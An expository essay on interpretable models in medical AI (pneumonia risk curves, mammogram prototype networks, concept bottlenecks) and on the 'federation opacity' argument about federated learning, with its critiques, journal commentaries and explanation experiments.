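Their reason was a readable if-then rule learned by one of the project's less accurate methods. It gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying, which was the effect of intensive care that London described. His essay attributes the pattern to the neural network, but the researchers found it in the rule and inferred that the network must have learned it from the same records.

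The developers could have repaired the network by retraining it without the patients who had asthma, but they were more worried about patterns that nobody had spotted. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also have received unusually aggressive care, in which case the network might recommend sending them home. They used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

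Caruana and colleagues returned to these records two decades later, with 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained on 9,847 and tested on the rest. They also trained models on nearly 200,000 other patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days, and tested them on some 100,000 more. The AUCs were as follows.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
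| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two are black boxes that combine many decision trees, and the curve-based models matched or beat both. The table doesn't include a neural network, but Caruana and colleagues report that the earlier neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset. That would put it near 0.86, about level with the GA2M.

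Asthma also lowered the predicted risk in the new model, but this time the developers could easily correct it because asthma had its own term. They could delete the term, or change it to raise the risk, without altering the other 55. Choosing the new value is harder. Most of the asthma patients had received the extra care, so the records hold little evidence of how they would have done without it. Deleting the term removes asthma from the prediction, which probably still underestimates the risk, and any higher value has to come from doctors' judgement.

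The repair would probably also lower the model's measured accuracy somewhat, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same care and had also done well. Rating them as high-risk would still make the model safer to use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the original version is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know what patients will cost under existing care.

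In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients, probably for the same reason as asthma. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* summarises a 2017 talk in which Caruana said that the 1990s network had probably learned the chest-pain pattern too, but that nobody knew at the time because it had not appeared in any rule. The heart rate curve had a strange gap, which led the researchers to find that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero. Hospitals had apparently entered zero whenever the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

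### Inputs that rise and fall together

One patient in the readmission study had a predicted readmission risk of 93%. The four largest contributions came from her hospital stays, which added 0.31 to her log-odds for 40 stays in total, 0.30 for 19 in the past year, 0.28 for 10 in the past six months and 0.21 for 4 in the past three months. These counts overlap, since a stay last month appears in all four, and another model could divide the same total contribution among them quite differently.

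Suppose two kidney tests, a and b, nearly always give the same result. Models that add a, (a + b)/2 or 2a − b to the risk will then make nearly the same predictions. In the third model, the curve for b slopes downwards. This correctly shows that the model subtracts b, but a doctor who reads the curve might wrongly conclude that a bad result on that test is good news about the kidneys.

Correlated inputs also make a model harder to repair. The pneumonia model had a separate input for wheezing, so if the developers dropped asthma and retrained, the wheezing curve could absorb part of the effect they meant to remove. They would have to check that curve as well.

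Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that the curves show correlations rather than causes, and that some would change if developers added or removed other inputs. They reply that a black box trained on the same data has the same problem, but hidden. That is fair, although it supports using the curves to raise questions about the data more than showing them to a doctor as facts about her patient.

Ustun and Rudin's method can prevent some of this by letting doctors rule out certain results in advance. The seizure score, for example, could not have given negative points for an earlier seizure. But if the pneumonia researchers had forbidden asthma from lowering the risk, the model would have left asthma out, and nobody would have learned that the records reflected the treatment as well as the disease.

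### Comparing an image with learned examples

A separate curve for each pixel makes no sense for an X-ray, because the same pixel may show lung in one patient and shoulder in another. Interpretable image models therefore start with an ordinary deep network and restrict only the steps that follow it.

One such design is the *prototype network*, which classifies an image by its resemblance to pieces of training images. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, built one for lumps on mammograms. Radiologists judge a lump partly by its edge, or margin. A sharp, smooth edge is reassuring, while a spiky one suggests cancer. The model works in four steps:

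1. The layers of a standard image network turn the area around the lump into a grid of 14 × 14 cells, each with 512 numbers.
2. The model compares every cell with each of its prototypes. A prototype is also a list of 512 numbers, and it corresponds to a patch of a real training mammogram.
3. For each prototype, it averages the similarities of the best-matching cells, and it combines these averages into a score for each type of margin: smooth, blurred or spiky.
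4. It uses the margin scores to estimate whether the lump is malignant.

The similarity in step 2 is ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)), where d is the squared distance between the two lists and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A close match with d = 0.1 scores about 2.4, and a poor one with d = 4 scores about 0.2. The radiologist sees which part of the edge matched, next to the earlier patient's mammogram it resembled. Barnett and colleagues argue that this is more useful than a probability of cancer alone, since doctors already recommend a biopsy for any lump more than 2% likely to be malignant.

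The developers first tried ProtoPNet, an existing design that had worked well for identifying birds. It did well on their validation images, but the regions it matched often had nothing to do with the edge of the lump. A radiologist then marked the relevant area on 30 of the 1,136 images, and the developers penalized prototypes during training for responding outside the marks. This improved the explanations and the accuracy. The design helped here because it displayed the shortcut, though someone who knew what an edge looks like still had to recognize it.

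IAIA-BL classified margins no worse than a black-box network trained on the same data. For malignancy, its AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the black box. With a test set of only 75, this gap could easily be chance, but it could also plausibly be real, because IAIA-BL judges malignancy from the margin alone, while the black box could use anything in the image.

Prototypes are usually criticised because the patches a network matches may not look alike to a radiologist. The network compares patches as lists of 512 numbers, and two lists can be close even when the images look different. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that changes too slight for people to notice, such as the traces left by image compression, can alter which prototypes a network rates as similar. A doctor who sees two spiky edges side by side will assume that the spikes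 produced the match, when it may have been the contrast.

The radiologist's marks partly solve this problem, because they show the network which region to use, though not which features within it. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024), a later version, learns prototypes at several scales, so that some can represent fine details of the edge. Neither the marks nor the added scales make the 512 numbers readable. Prototype networks are interpretable from the comparison with prototypes onwards, but their earlier layers are as opaque as those of any other network.

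### Predicting named findings first

*Concept bottleneck models* base their predictions on findings that doctors already have names for. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used them to grade arthritis on knee X-rays. One part of the model uses the image to predict ten findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second part calculates the grade from those ten values alone. The average error was about 0.42 of a grade, slightly lower than the 0.44 of an ordinary network.

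A doctor can also correct the model halfway. If it reports a narrowed joint and she can see that the joint is normal, she changes that value and the second part recalculates the grade. In a simulation that replaced two findings per X-ray with the correct values, the error fell to about 0.3. The doctor in the readmission case wanted to make this kind of correction when she knew about the daughter. But the model depends on experts having graded every finding on every training X-ray, which few hospitals could afford to repeat for a new disease.

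The main criticism is *concept leakage*. The first part outputs a number for bone spurs, such as 0.83, rather than a plain yes or no, and if developers train both parts together, the decimals can carry other information. A value of 0.83 might come to mean "spurs, and an elderly patient", and 0.87 "spurs, and a young one". Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They had a model classify digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?", on images that contained no 4s or 5s. The model did clearly better than guessing, even though the concepts should have been useless.

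Leakage undermines the correction step. When the doctor changes 0.83 to 1, she also removes any other information encoded in the number, and the grade may get worse. Developers can reduce this by training the second part separately on the experts' own yes-or-no labels, but then it can't use information missing from the list of findings. In Koh and colleagues' test on bird photographs, the separately trained version misidentified about 24%, the version trained together 20%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. On knees there was hardly any difference, probably because arthritis grades are defined by findings on the list.

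### A simpler model for breast cancer risk

A much larger comparison shows the clearest loss of accuracy. Mirai is a deep network that predicts from a screening mammogram whether a woman will develop breast cancer within one to five years. Its developers trained it on 56,786 patients, and it has done well at seven hospitals on three continents. To learn how it worked, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024), in *AsymMirai*, gave it examinations in which one breast image was a mirror copy of the other. Mirai consistently rated these as low-risk, even when they showed lesions that needed attention, so it evidently relied on differences between the two breasts.

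AsymMirai uses only the differences between the left and right breasts. It has the same image layers as Mirai, but then simply subtracts the left breast's features from the right's at each location, finds the window where they differ most, and turns that difference into a score. The window covers one twenty-fifth of each view, and the radiologist can see where it is.

| Prediction | AsymMirai | Mirai |
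|---|---|---|
| Cancer within 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Cancer within 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Cancer within 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Donnelly and colleagues call this performance similar, which understates the differences. None of these gaps in AUC is likely to be due to chance, and in a screening programme they could lead to many missed cancers or unnecessary scans.

AsymMirai, the simpler model, does show some of its mistakes. In three women who did not develop cancer, its window had landed on an asymmetry caused by an implant, poor positioning or harmless calcium deposits. Mirai was also wrong about two of the three, and nothing in its output would have warned a radiologist. But AsymMirai's display shows only where the breasts differ, not which feature of the tissue the network responded to. It also does not show why both models did worse for African American women, with three-year AUCs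 of 0.63 and 0.69, than for white women, with 0.73 and 0.77.

### How much accuracy interpretability costs

Rudin gives a reason to expect interpretable models to lose little accuracy. Many different models usually fit a limited set of patient records about equally well. If there are a great many such models, at least one is likely to be simple enough for people to understand, and she argues that developers should look for it before settling for a black box. She calls the collection of near-equal models the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

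The argument makes an accurate simple model likely but does not guarantee one. It is most convincing for clinical records, where each input already means something and much of what decides the outcome was never written down. If those missing facts matter most, no model can do much better than another. The comparisons are consistent with this, since the GA2M matched boosted trees on both of Caruana's problems and the seizure score came within 0.02 of a neural network. But simplicity alone isn't enough. Logistic regression lost about 0.03 on readmission, while the GA2M kept its accuracy because it can fit curved relationships.

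Large pretrained models have not overtaken boosted trees on hospital records. TabPFN-3 is a neural network trained in advance on many other tables so that it can make predictions from a new one almost at once. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), it scored 0.792 on MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records, while XGBoost, a standard form of boosted trees, scored 0.819. On eICU, a collection from intensive care units, the scores were 0.759 and 0.792. TabPFN-3 led on small datasets about diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer, but by margins no wider than the variation in the results. XGBoost is also a black box, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretable models. But if interpretable additive models perform about as well as boosted trees, they should not be far behind the newest networks on records like these.

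The results are different for images. In mammography, IAIA-BL was 0.03 behind its black box on malignancy, and AsymMirai was 0.04 to 0.05 behind on future cancer. Rudin, who co-wrote both studies, has nevertheless claimed that interpretable networks can match black boxes on images. There was no loss on knee X-rays, but experts had already written down everything that matters for that task. The black boxes in these comparisons were also modest by current standards. IAIA-BL, for example, was compared with VGG-16, which dates from 2014. A hospital choosing today would compare an interpretable model with networks trained on far more images, so the gap could well be wider.

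Written notes pose the same difficulty as pixels. An additive model can count words, but the word "pneumonia" appears in both "signs of pneumonia" and "no sign of pneumonia", which mean opposite things. A hospital could have a language model extract named findings from the notes, then add them up in a point score. Only the extraction would be opaque, and a doctor could check the extracted findings against the note, much as a second specialist can check the EEG reading behind a 2HELPS2B score.

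Because the loss in accuracy varies so much, Rudin has suggested that organisations that introduce a black box should have to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. For the seizure network, the report would have shown that the interpretable model had an AUC 0.02 lower but allowed more patients to be safely taken off monitoring. For Mirai, the AUC would have been 0.05 lower, and a hospital would have had to decide whether seeing the window was worth that loss.

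## The argument that federated training adds a second opacity

Caruana and colleagues could read their pneumonia model, but they had to go back to the patients' records to explain the gap in its heart rate curve. In a federated network, nobody can open all the records. Hatherley and colleagues argue in their 2025 preprint that this gives medical AI a second black box.

### Two kinds of opacity

In one of their examples, a doctor uses a federated model that estimates a patient's risk of developing breast cancer within five years at 73%. The patient asks how the model arrived at that figure, and the doctor can't tell her. This is *inference opacity*, which means not knowing why a model gave this output for this patient. The same thing would happen with a deep network trained on pooled data.

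Suppose the doctor wonders whether the model learned from enough women like this one. The developers of a pooled model could look through the training data and tell her. In a federated network, each site can look only at its own patients' data, and the developers can't look at any. *Federation opacity* means that nobody can access, analyse or curate the whole training dataset. Hatherley and colleagues call the combination of this and the model's own opacity a *double black box*.

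Either kind of opacity can occur without the other. If hospitals used federated training to build a point score, a patient could see that she got two points for her family history, but nobody could go through all the cases behind those points. If one hospital trained a deep network on its own records, it could go through all the cases, but the patient couldn't see how her family history affected the result. A federated network can therefore have both kinds without either making the other worse. The preprint's one argument connecting them is that federated training rules out explanations that point to training cases.

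The peer-reviewed version, *Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the American Journal of Bioethics. Its title no longer mentions the double black box. The abstract argues that many expected benefits of federated learning are exaggerated, misleading or incomplete, often because of federation opacity. It emphasises fairness between institutions, accountability, and attacks that corrupt the training data, but doesn't mention the double black box or explainability, which had its own section in the preprint.

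The argument is stronger when it emphasizes the problems described in the abstract, which would arise even with a model that everyone could read. The definition of federation opacity does not imply that a federated network's outputs are harder to explain than a pooled one's, and only experiments can show whether they are. The problems in the abstract have also received less attention than privacy. In *Ethics In Federated Learning*, Jones and Barbereau (2026) reviewed 27 papers and interviewed seven practitioners, and found that privacy dominated while accountability, fairness and transparency got comparatively little discussion.

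### Bias that nobody can see

Hatherley and colleagues argue that developers who cannot see the data cannot tell whether it underrepresents some group of patients or whether the labels are reliable. A first-year resident may label the scans at one hospital, while several experienced doctors agree on each label at another. Scanners also differ in contrast, noise and sharpness, and dentistry alone uses more than 100 models of CT scanner. Because the scans cannot leave the hospital, developers cannot hire outside labellers, so each hospital's own busy doctors have to label them.

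Hatherley and colleagues go too far, however, when they write that studies of federated learning in healthcare cannot provide any information about the training data, because sites can send counts. Federated averaging already requires the number of patients at each site, and EXAM's developers knew that one of their sites had almost only mild cases. A hospital network can find out how many Black women over 70 are in its training data by asking each site for a count and adding them up.

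Simple counts would have revealed only some of the biases in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia networks. A table of labels would have shown the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals. No table would have included the emergency department's reversed X-rays, because nobody asks for a count of reversed images before seeing one. Those X-rays were all at one hospital, though, so its own staff could have found them. The metal left-right markers would have been harder to notice. A marker identifies a hospital only if it looks different from the markers used elsewhere, and staff who see the same one every day have no reason to think it strange. Federated training hides this kind of bias most effectively, because it comes from a difference between sites that nobody has thought to measure.

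Rare diseases raise a similar worry. Developers with pooled data can notice that a condition is scarce and look for more cases, but Hatherley and colleagues see no such opportunity in a federated network. Once a network's cases have been counted, however, its organizers can recruit another hospital that treats the disease, or have sites give the rare cases more weight in local training. The main difficulty is checking that two hospitals mean the same thing by the diagnosis.

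They are also concerned about a site whose patients differ from everyone else's, because averaging dilutes its updates, as it did hospital C's in the earlier example. C can measure how well the shared model does on its own patients and report it, so federation does not hide the result. The network could then give more influence to the sites where the model does worst, although this may lower its accuracy at the others. Deciding whether that is fair would be no easier if all the data were in one place.

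### Faults, attacks and free riders

Suppose one hospital contributes badly labelled data, the model learns a false association, and patients elsewhere get the wrong treatment. Hatherley and colleagues argue that the hospital network may be unable to trace the fault to its source, so it could not hold that hospital responsible or deter others from similar carelessness. It might have to withdraw the model from every site and redesign it, which could disrupt care.

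Unless the network uses secure aggregation, the server receives a separate update from each site in every round and can store these updates. But an unusual update is not enough to identify its cause, because bad labels and unusual patients can both produce one.

Federation also changes who should have checked the data. If developers hold all the data and never look at it, a patient harmed by bad labels can blame them. In a federated network, the developers and the hospital that used the model can both reply that they had no access to the mislabeled data. The hospital that supplied the bad labels may not know that they hurt anyone. Each of the three has a reasonable excuse, which makes this the strongest part of the argument about accountability.

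Someone might also corrupt the model on purpose, which is called *poisoning*. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a site's training cases. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update that the site sends. Suppose hospital C, which has only a tenth of the patients, reports −4.0 instead of −0.4 for the weight in that example. The average falls from 0.32 to 0.30 + 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.04, so one small hospital has reversed the sign of a weight in the shared model.

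Federation opacity, which Hatherley and colleagues blame for this vulnerability, explains only part of it. Seeing the data helps against crude data poisoning, such as swapped diagnoses, but much less when the attacker adds noise that the eye cannot detect, as some attacks do. Model poisoning is possible because sites do their own training, and a server that could see all of C's records would still have to repeat C's training to show that the update was false. The preprint also notes that few studies have required the server to authenticate sites before accepting their updates. A network could close this ordinary security gap without seeing anyone's data.

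*Free riders* are sites that benefit from the shared model while contributing little. A hospital could train on a few carelessly labelled scans and receive the same model as one that labelled thousands with care. Hospitals that contribute data may also have to pay a fee to use the model. Because federated averaging gives more influence to sites with more cases, managers may press doctors to spend time labelling that they would otherwise spend with patients.

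A network could reward sites according to how much they improve the model, but that is hard to measure. If the test patients mostly resemble those of hospitals A and B, hospital C's contribution will look useless or harmful, even if C is the only site that treats a neglected group. Hatherley and colleagues warn that penalties would then fall on patients who had no part in the hospital's behaviour.

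### Explanations that point to training cases

A doctor who doubts the 73% might want to know which earlier patients led the network to it. Methods for finding this out are called *training data attribution*. The preprint argues that federated learning blocks them, but accepts that explanations based on the patient's own data or the network's internal workings remain possible.

The best-known method is the *influence function*, which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It estimates how the model's error for one patient would change if a particular training case had counted for slightly more:

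I = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(train)

Here L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. ∇L(train) is a list of slopes, one for each weight in the network, showing how the loss on the training case would change if that weight rose a little. ∇L(test) is the same list for the patient in question. H, the *Hessian*, measures how quickly the slopes change as the weights move, averaged over all the training cases.

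The formula follows from two steps. If a training case counts for a small extra amount ε, the weights move by about −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(train). This movement reduces the case's own loss, and H measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weights move. Multiplying the movement by the patient's slopes gives the change in her loss. A positive I means the case made the model's prediction for her worse. Removing the case from a training set of n would change her loss by roughly −I/n.

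The formula needs the patient's true outcome, because the loss compares the prediction with it. When the outcome is not yet known, developers can use the slopes of the score instead.

Hospitals A, B and C can do this calculation together without sharing a record. Suppose the model has a single weight, so that each list of slopes is one number:

1. The patient is at B, which finds that her slope is 0.8.
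2. Each hospital works out H on its own cases and gets 2 at A, 1 at B and 5 at C. The server averages these by numbers of patients: 0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.
3. The server divides 0.8 by 2 and sends the result, 0.4, to all three.
4. C multiplies 0.4 by the slope of one of its own cases, −1.5, and reverses the sign. The influence of that case is 0.6.

The case made the prediction for this patient worse, and removing it from the 10,000 would lower her loss by about 0.00006. C can repeat step 4 for all its patients, rank them, and check the top-ranked files. If 200 of them share the same labelling mistake, their combined effect is not trivial.

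Step 2 can be approximated for a real network without writing out H, which would have about 2.8 trillion entries for the larger of McMahan and colleagues' digit networks described earlier (1,663,370 weights). Even with pooled data, developers use methods that approach the answer gradually and need only the product of H with a list of numbers at each step. Each site can compute that product on its own cases and the server can average the results, which takes one exchange per step. If the method took 50 steps, explaining the result for one patient would need a quarter as many exchanges as EXAM's 200 rounds of training, although the same exchanges could serve several patients.

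TracIn, another method the preprint lists, does not need H. It compares the slopes for the patient with those for the training case at several points during training. Federated training provides such points, since every site receives a new copy of the shared weights in each round and could save it.

| What the doctor or developer wants | In a federated network |
|---|---|
| Influence scores for training cases | Possible, but slow, and every site has to take part |
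| Checking an influential case for errors | Possible only for staff at the site that holds it |
| Showing the case to a doctor at another hospital | Forbidden, unless the site can lawfully release it |
| Keeping the patient's own data private during the calculation | Not guaranteed, because the slopes can leak information about her |

The third row describes the real loss, but pooling the data would not always avoid it. The developer of a pooled model could open one patient's mammogram but might have no right to show it to another patient's doctor.

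The leak in the last row can expose patients at both the site that asks and the sites that answer. The millions of slopes computed from one woman's mammogram may let an attacker reconstruct part of the image. An unusually high score sent back by C may reveal that C once treated someone very much like her. Sites can avoid the second leak by withholding their scores, but then the doctor who asked learns nothing.

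The calculation also depends on sites staying in the network. C has to keep its training cases unchanged and answer requests long after training has ended. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research* notes that the remedy may be unclear when a site withdraws after contributing to the shared model, and recommends recording contributions and agreeing exit clauses beforehand. If C leaves and deletes its files, nobody can calculate the influence of its patients, though their data still affect every prediction.

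In the preprint, Hatherley and colleagues argue that attribution is impossible because federated learning exists to guarantee that nobody can make inferences about the training data from the finished model. Plain federated learning offers no such guarantee, as they point out in their discussion of security, where they describe attacks that recover patient data a federated model has memorised.

Differential privacy comes much closer to that guarantee, and when it is strong, each case has hardly any influence to report. The same conflict would exist if the developers had pooled the data and added the noise themselves.

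Even where the calculation is possible, its results may be unreliable because the formula assumes that training has reached the point where the average loss over all cases is lowest. Deep networks rarely reach that point exactly, and federated averaging can end up further from it when sites train alone for many steps. A developer could use a rough ranking of the cases to decide which files to check for labelling errors, but a doctor should not tell a patient that her 73% came from five particular women.

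### Who loses access

How much federated training differs from pooled training depends on who wants to see the data. If the doctor with the 73% had used a commercial product trained on pooled data, she usually couldn't have seen that data either. The preprint defines federation opacity as "stakeholders" being unable to access the data, which on a loose reading describes most medical AI. The definition distinguishes federated training only if it means that nobody has access.

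| Who | Model trained on pooled data | Federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can see all the training data | Can see none of it |
| Hospital that contributed patients | Can see its own records, and the rest only if the developer allows it | Can see its own records and decides how to prepare them |
| Hospital that buys the finished model | Usually sees nothing | Sees nothing |
| Clinician | Usually sees nothing | Sees at most the records of her own hospital |
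| Auditor | Can ask one organisation for everything | Has to ask every site |

Federated training reduces transparency most for the developer. A contributing hospital may even gain some, since it does not have to hand its records to a company and rely on others to clean them properly. Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026), in *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, suggest that keeping data holders involved in checking the data may be an advantage of federated learning and of swarm learning, a variant without a central server.

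Pooling helps the clinician only indirectly, if the developer examines the data, and developers often have not. The teams that built the COVID-19 detectors had access to every image, but outsiders, DeGrave and colleagues, exposed the shortcuts.

They could do that because the images were public. Hatherley and colleagues note that developers have trained many medical systems on large public datasets. When federated training replaces those datasets, everyone loses access to the data, including the independent researchers who have found some of the worst faults. Outsiders could still test a federated model on other patients, or swap the markers on an X-ray and see whether the score changes. They could find a shortcut this way, but they could not check the training images to see where it came from.

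But hospitals usually choose federated training because they cannot pool their data, so they often cannot train a pooled model on the same patients. The alternative to EXAM was a separate model at each institute. Each model's developers could have inspected every case, but these models did far worse than EXAM at predicting oxygen needs, especially for other institutes' patients. A hospital might reasonably accept training data that nobody can fully examine in return for an improvement of that size, if someone has tested the model properly at other hospitals.

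### The replies in the journal

Of the ten short commentaries the journal printed with the article, *Federated Learning is Still Machine Learning!* (2026) disagrees with it most. It lists privacy, consent, labelling and continual learning as challenges common to all medical machine learning, and treats accountability, free riders, bias and rare diseases as challenges for centralised models too. It is right about most of the list, since pooled datasets also have bad labels and missing groups. But no member of a federated network can search the data at all the sites for faults nobody suspected, as the holder of a pooled dataset can.

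Several other commentaries accept the concept and discuss whom it harms. In *Whose Federation? Federation Opacity Through a Global Health Lens*, Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong (2026) ask whether participants in networks that span rich and poor countries can tell whose patients, priorities and diseases a model mostly reflects, and which institutions have the resources to shape it. EXAM is a small example because a hospital in another country could not have discovered from its own records that the developers had filled gaps with Boston averages.

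Some of the information Viens, Dolatabadi and Kong want is easy to publish. Federated averaging weights each site by its share of the patients, so a network can publish a table showing that, say, 90% of the influence lies with hospitals in high-income countries. The table would not give the other sites more influence, or show whether the disease labels, chosen before training began, suited the clinics with the fewest patients.

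Acevedo, AL-Louzi and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Federation?*, argue that fairness between institutions is not enough and call for governance centred on communities. They also argue that federated learning is incompatible with open science. This is correct about the data, since no outside team can repeat the training unless every hospital agrees, but it is too strong if open science includes sharing code and models, since EXAM's weights are public.

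*Many Hands, But Who Is In Control?* (2026) describes two types of control gap in federated healthcare. Its title recalls an old problem in ethics, that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. In EXAM, doctors at each hospital decided how much oxygen to give, the developers decided to treat that as the oxygen patients needed, and the server averaged the training results. If a patient were wrongly sent home because of a low score, each step would look defensible on its own.

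*Federation Opacity and the Risks of Recursion in High-Stakes Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the idea to choosing patients for transplants. A model that helps decide who receives an organ also affects which patients' surgical outcomes are available to train the next version. Patients it wrongly ranked low may never get the transplant that would have shown the mistake. This also happens with pooled data, but a developer with all the records could at least compare the patients whom different hospitals turned down.

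Other commentaries discuss remedies. *A Question of Benchmarking* (2026) describes zero-knowledge attestation, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement true without revealing the information behind it. A hospital might prove that its training set contained at least 500 women over 70 without showing anyone a record. The proof would cover what the records contain, but not whether the diagnoses in them were correct.

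*Federation Opacity as Governance Opportunity* (2026) proposes a fiduciary model. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a family doctor, has a duty to act in the interests of people who cannot supervise the work themselves. The model suits federation opacity because patients and clinicians could not inspect the training data even if the law allowed it, so they need someone with a duty to inspect it for them. But a fiduciary could do little without the right to enter each hospital and open its files, and federated networks are designed to avoid granting that access. A network could give that right to one named person at each site, who would check its cases against common standards and report what went wrong. These inspectors would still miss differences that show up only when two hospitals' images are compared side by side, unless the hospitals also let them exchange a few examples.

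## Experiments comparing explanations from federated and pooled training

To test whether federated training makes a network's outputs harder to explain, researchers train the same network once on pooled data and once by federated training, then compare the two models' explanations for the same patients. This requires data they are allowed to pool, so most divide an existing pooled dataset into simulated sites and train as if the sites could not share data.

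Until recently, few studies had compared explanations from federated and pooled training. *Interplay between Federated Learning and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Lopez-Ramos, Leiser and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work up to April 2023 that combined federated learning with explanation tools or interpretable models. Only one of the 37 studies measured how federated training changed explanations, and it predicted the length of taxi journeys. The participants' own models ranked the inputs differently, but the combined rankings were consistent with the pooled model's. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues warned against taking the shortage of studies as evidence that federated training has no effect.

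### A different explanation or a worse one

Suppose a hospital has two equally accurate readmission models. One relies mainly on past admissions and the other on the number of medicines, which predicts readmission about as well because patients with many admissions usually take many medicines. For the man with heart failure, a faithful explanation would put his three admissions first for one model and his eleven medicines first for the other, and neither explanation would be worse.

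Explanations from pooled and federated models can be similar without being good. Guided backpropagation can draw much the same outline of the heart for a trained network and one with randomized weights, so its maps for a pooled model and a federated one would probably also match closely while revealing little about either model.

The similarity and quality of heatmaps need separate measurements. Correlating two heatmaps, or measuring how far their brightest areas overlap, shows only how similar they are. Measuring their quality requires a deletion test such as the AOPC or a comparison with a radiologist's outline.

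### Evenly divided data

Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *The privacy-explainability trade-off*, made the broadest comparison, with 11 datasets, seven network designs and nine explanation methods. Six datasets contained images and five contained measurements over time, with subjects ranging from skin lesions and heartbeats to faces and scanned business documents. They trained 128 models in four ways: on pooled data, by federated averaging, with differential privacy, and by federated averaging with differential privacy.

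Models trained with federated averaging alone were about as accurate as the pooled ones. Deletion tests on images showed no clear winner overall, although federated training tended to rank higher on the medical and artificial images. The federated models' heatmaps were also sometimes smoother and more concentrated. Saifullah and colleagues suggest that averaging the sites' models stops the shared model from overemphasising fine detail and noise. Smoother heatmaps are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful. Saifullah and colleagues reported most results as average ranks, which show how often one kind of training beat another but not by how much.

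A federated model's explanation can differ from a pooled model's without being worse. In one dataset of artificial skin lesions, the shapes drawn inside each lesion determine its class, so the researchers knew which shapes mattered. For one image, the pooled model's map highlighted a rectangle and a star, while the federated model's map highlighted only the rectangle. Both shapes were relevant, but the rectangle was enough to classify the image because it appears in only one of the two classes. Each map could therefore be right about its own model.

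The main weakness of this evidence is that Saifullah and colleagues gave every simulated site the same amount of data with the same mix of cases. This is the easiest setting for federated averaging, because local training changes the weights in roughly the same way at every site. Their results suggest that averaging does little harm by itself, but they may not hold across real hospitals, whose patients and scanners differ.

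### Brain age at 57 sites

In *Exploring Explainability in Federated Learning*, Fasano, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) used a dataset with real differences between sites. Their network estimates a person's age from a brain MRI, which is useful because a brain that looks much older than the person's actual age may be a sign of disease. The scans came from healthy people at 57 sites around the world. Some sites had scanned fewer than 30 people and others more than 700, and many covered only a narrow range of ages.

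The researchers trained one pooled model and 14 federated ones. Nine of the federated models used the real sites, and the other five used 57 artificial sites of equal size, made by reassigning people so that every site had a similar spread of ages. The researchers also varied how many sites took part in each round and how long the sites trained between rounds. For some models they replaced federated averaging with FedProx, which adds a penalty, (μ/2)‖w − w_t‖², for moving a site's weights w far from the shared weights w_t.

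They then used DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values, to give every point in the brain a share of the predicted age for 757 test scans. For each scan, they correlated each federated model's map of these values with the pooled model's, point by point. They also added up the values within each of 68 brain regions and counted the regions whose total rose or fell with the person's age.

| Training | Average error in predicted age (years) | Correlation with the pooled model's maps | Regions linked to age (of 68) |
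|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 3.34 | – | 55 |
| Federated, evened-out sites | 4.32 to 6.61 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 49 to 60 |
| Federated, real sites | 5.81 to 8.71 | about 0 | 54 to 63 |

The maps from real sites had almost nothing in common with the pooled model's, and evening out the sites helped only slightly. Neither FedProx nor longer local training made much difference. But federated models agreed more with one another when more sites took part in each round, especially if the sites were evened out.

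Fasano and colleagues recommend that clinics standardise how they collect data, to make the sites more alike. This might reduce differences between scanners, but their experiment evened out the sites by moving people between hospitals. Standardising data collection would not change which patients a hospital treats, so a children's hospital would still not have a normal spread of ages.

They also report that some federated models trained on real sites captured the biology of ageing better than the pooled model, because they linked more regions to age. This is doubtful, since those models were much worse at predicting age and the number of linked regions is a weak test. Shapley values add up to the difference between the predicted age and a reference, so if a model's predictions rise with age, the totals for some regions must rise too. A model that spreads these values thinly over the whole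 brain will link more regions to age than one that concentrates them in a few informative regions. With 757 people, even a correlation of about 0.1 is statistically significant. When the researchers compared how strongly the regions were linked to age, they found no significant difference between the models (p = 0.21).

The correlations measure similarity, and the region counts measure whether the maps are biologically plausible. Neither measures faithfulness, so the study does not show that the federated models' explanations were worse.

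### Less accurate models and random starts

It is also unclear whether federated training caused the difference between the maps. The federated models were less accurate, and a network that is off by nearly six years has probably learned different features from one that is off by three, however they were trained. Saifullah and colleagues tuned their models to similar accuracy for this reason. Researchers could test this on the brain scans by stopping a pooled model's training early, while its error was still 5.81 years, and comparing its maps with those of the finished pooled model. If these maps differed as much as the federated and pooled maps did, lower accuracy would be enough to explain the result.

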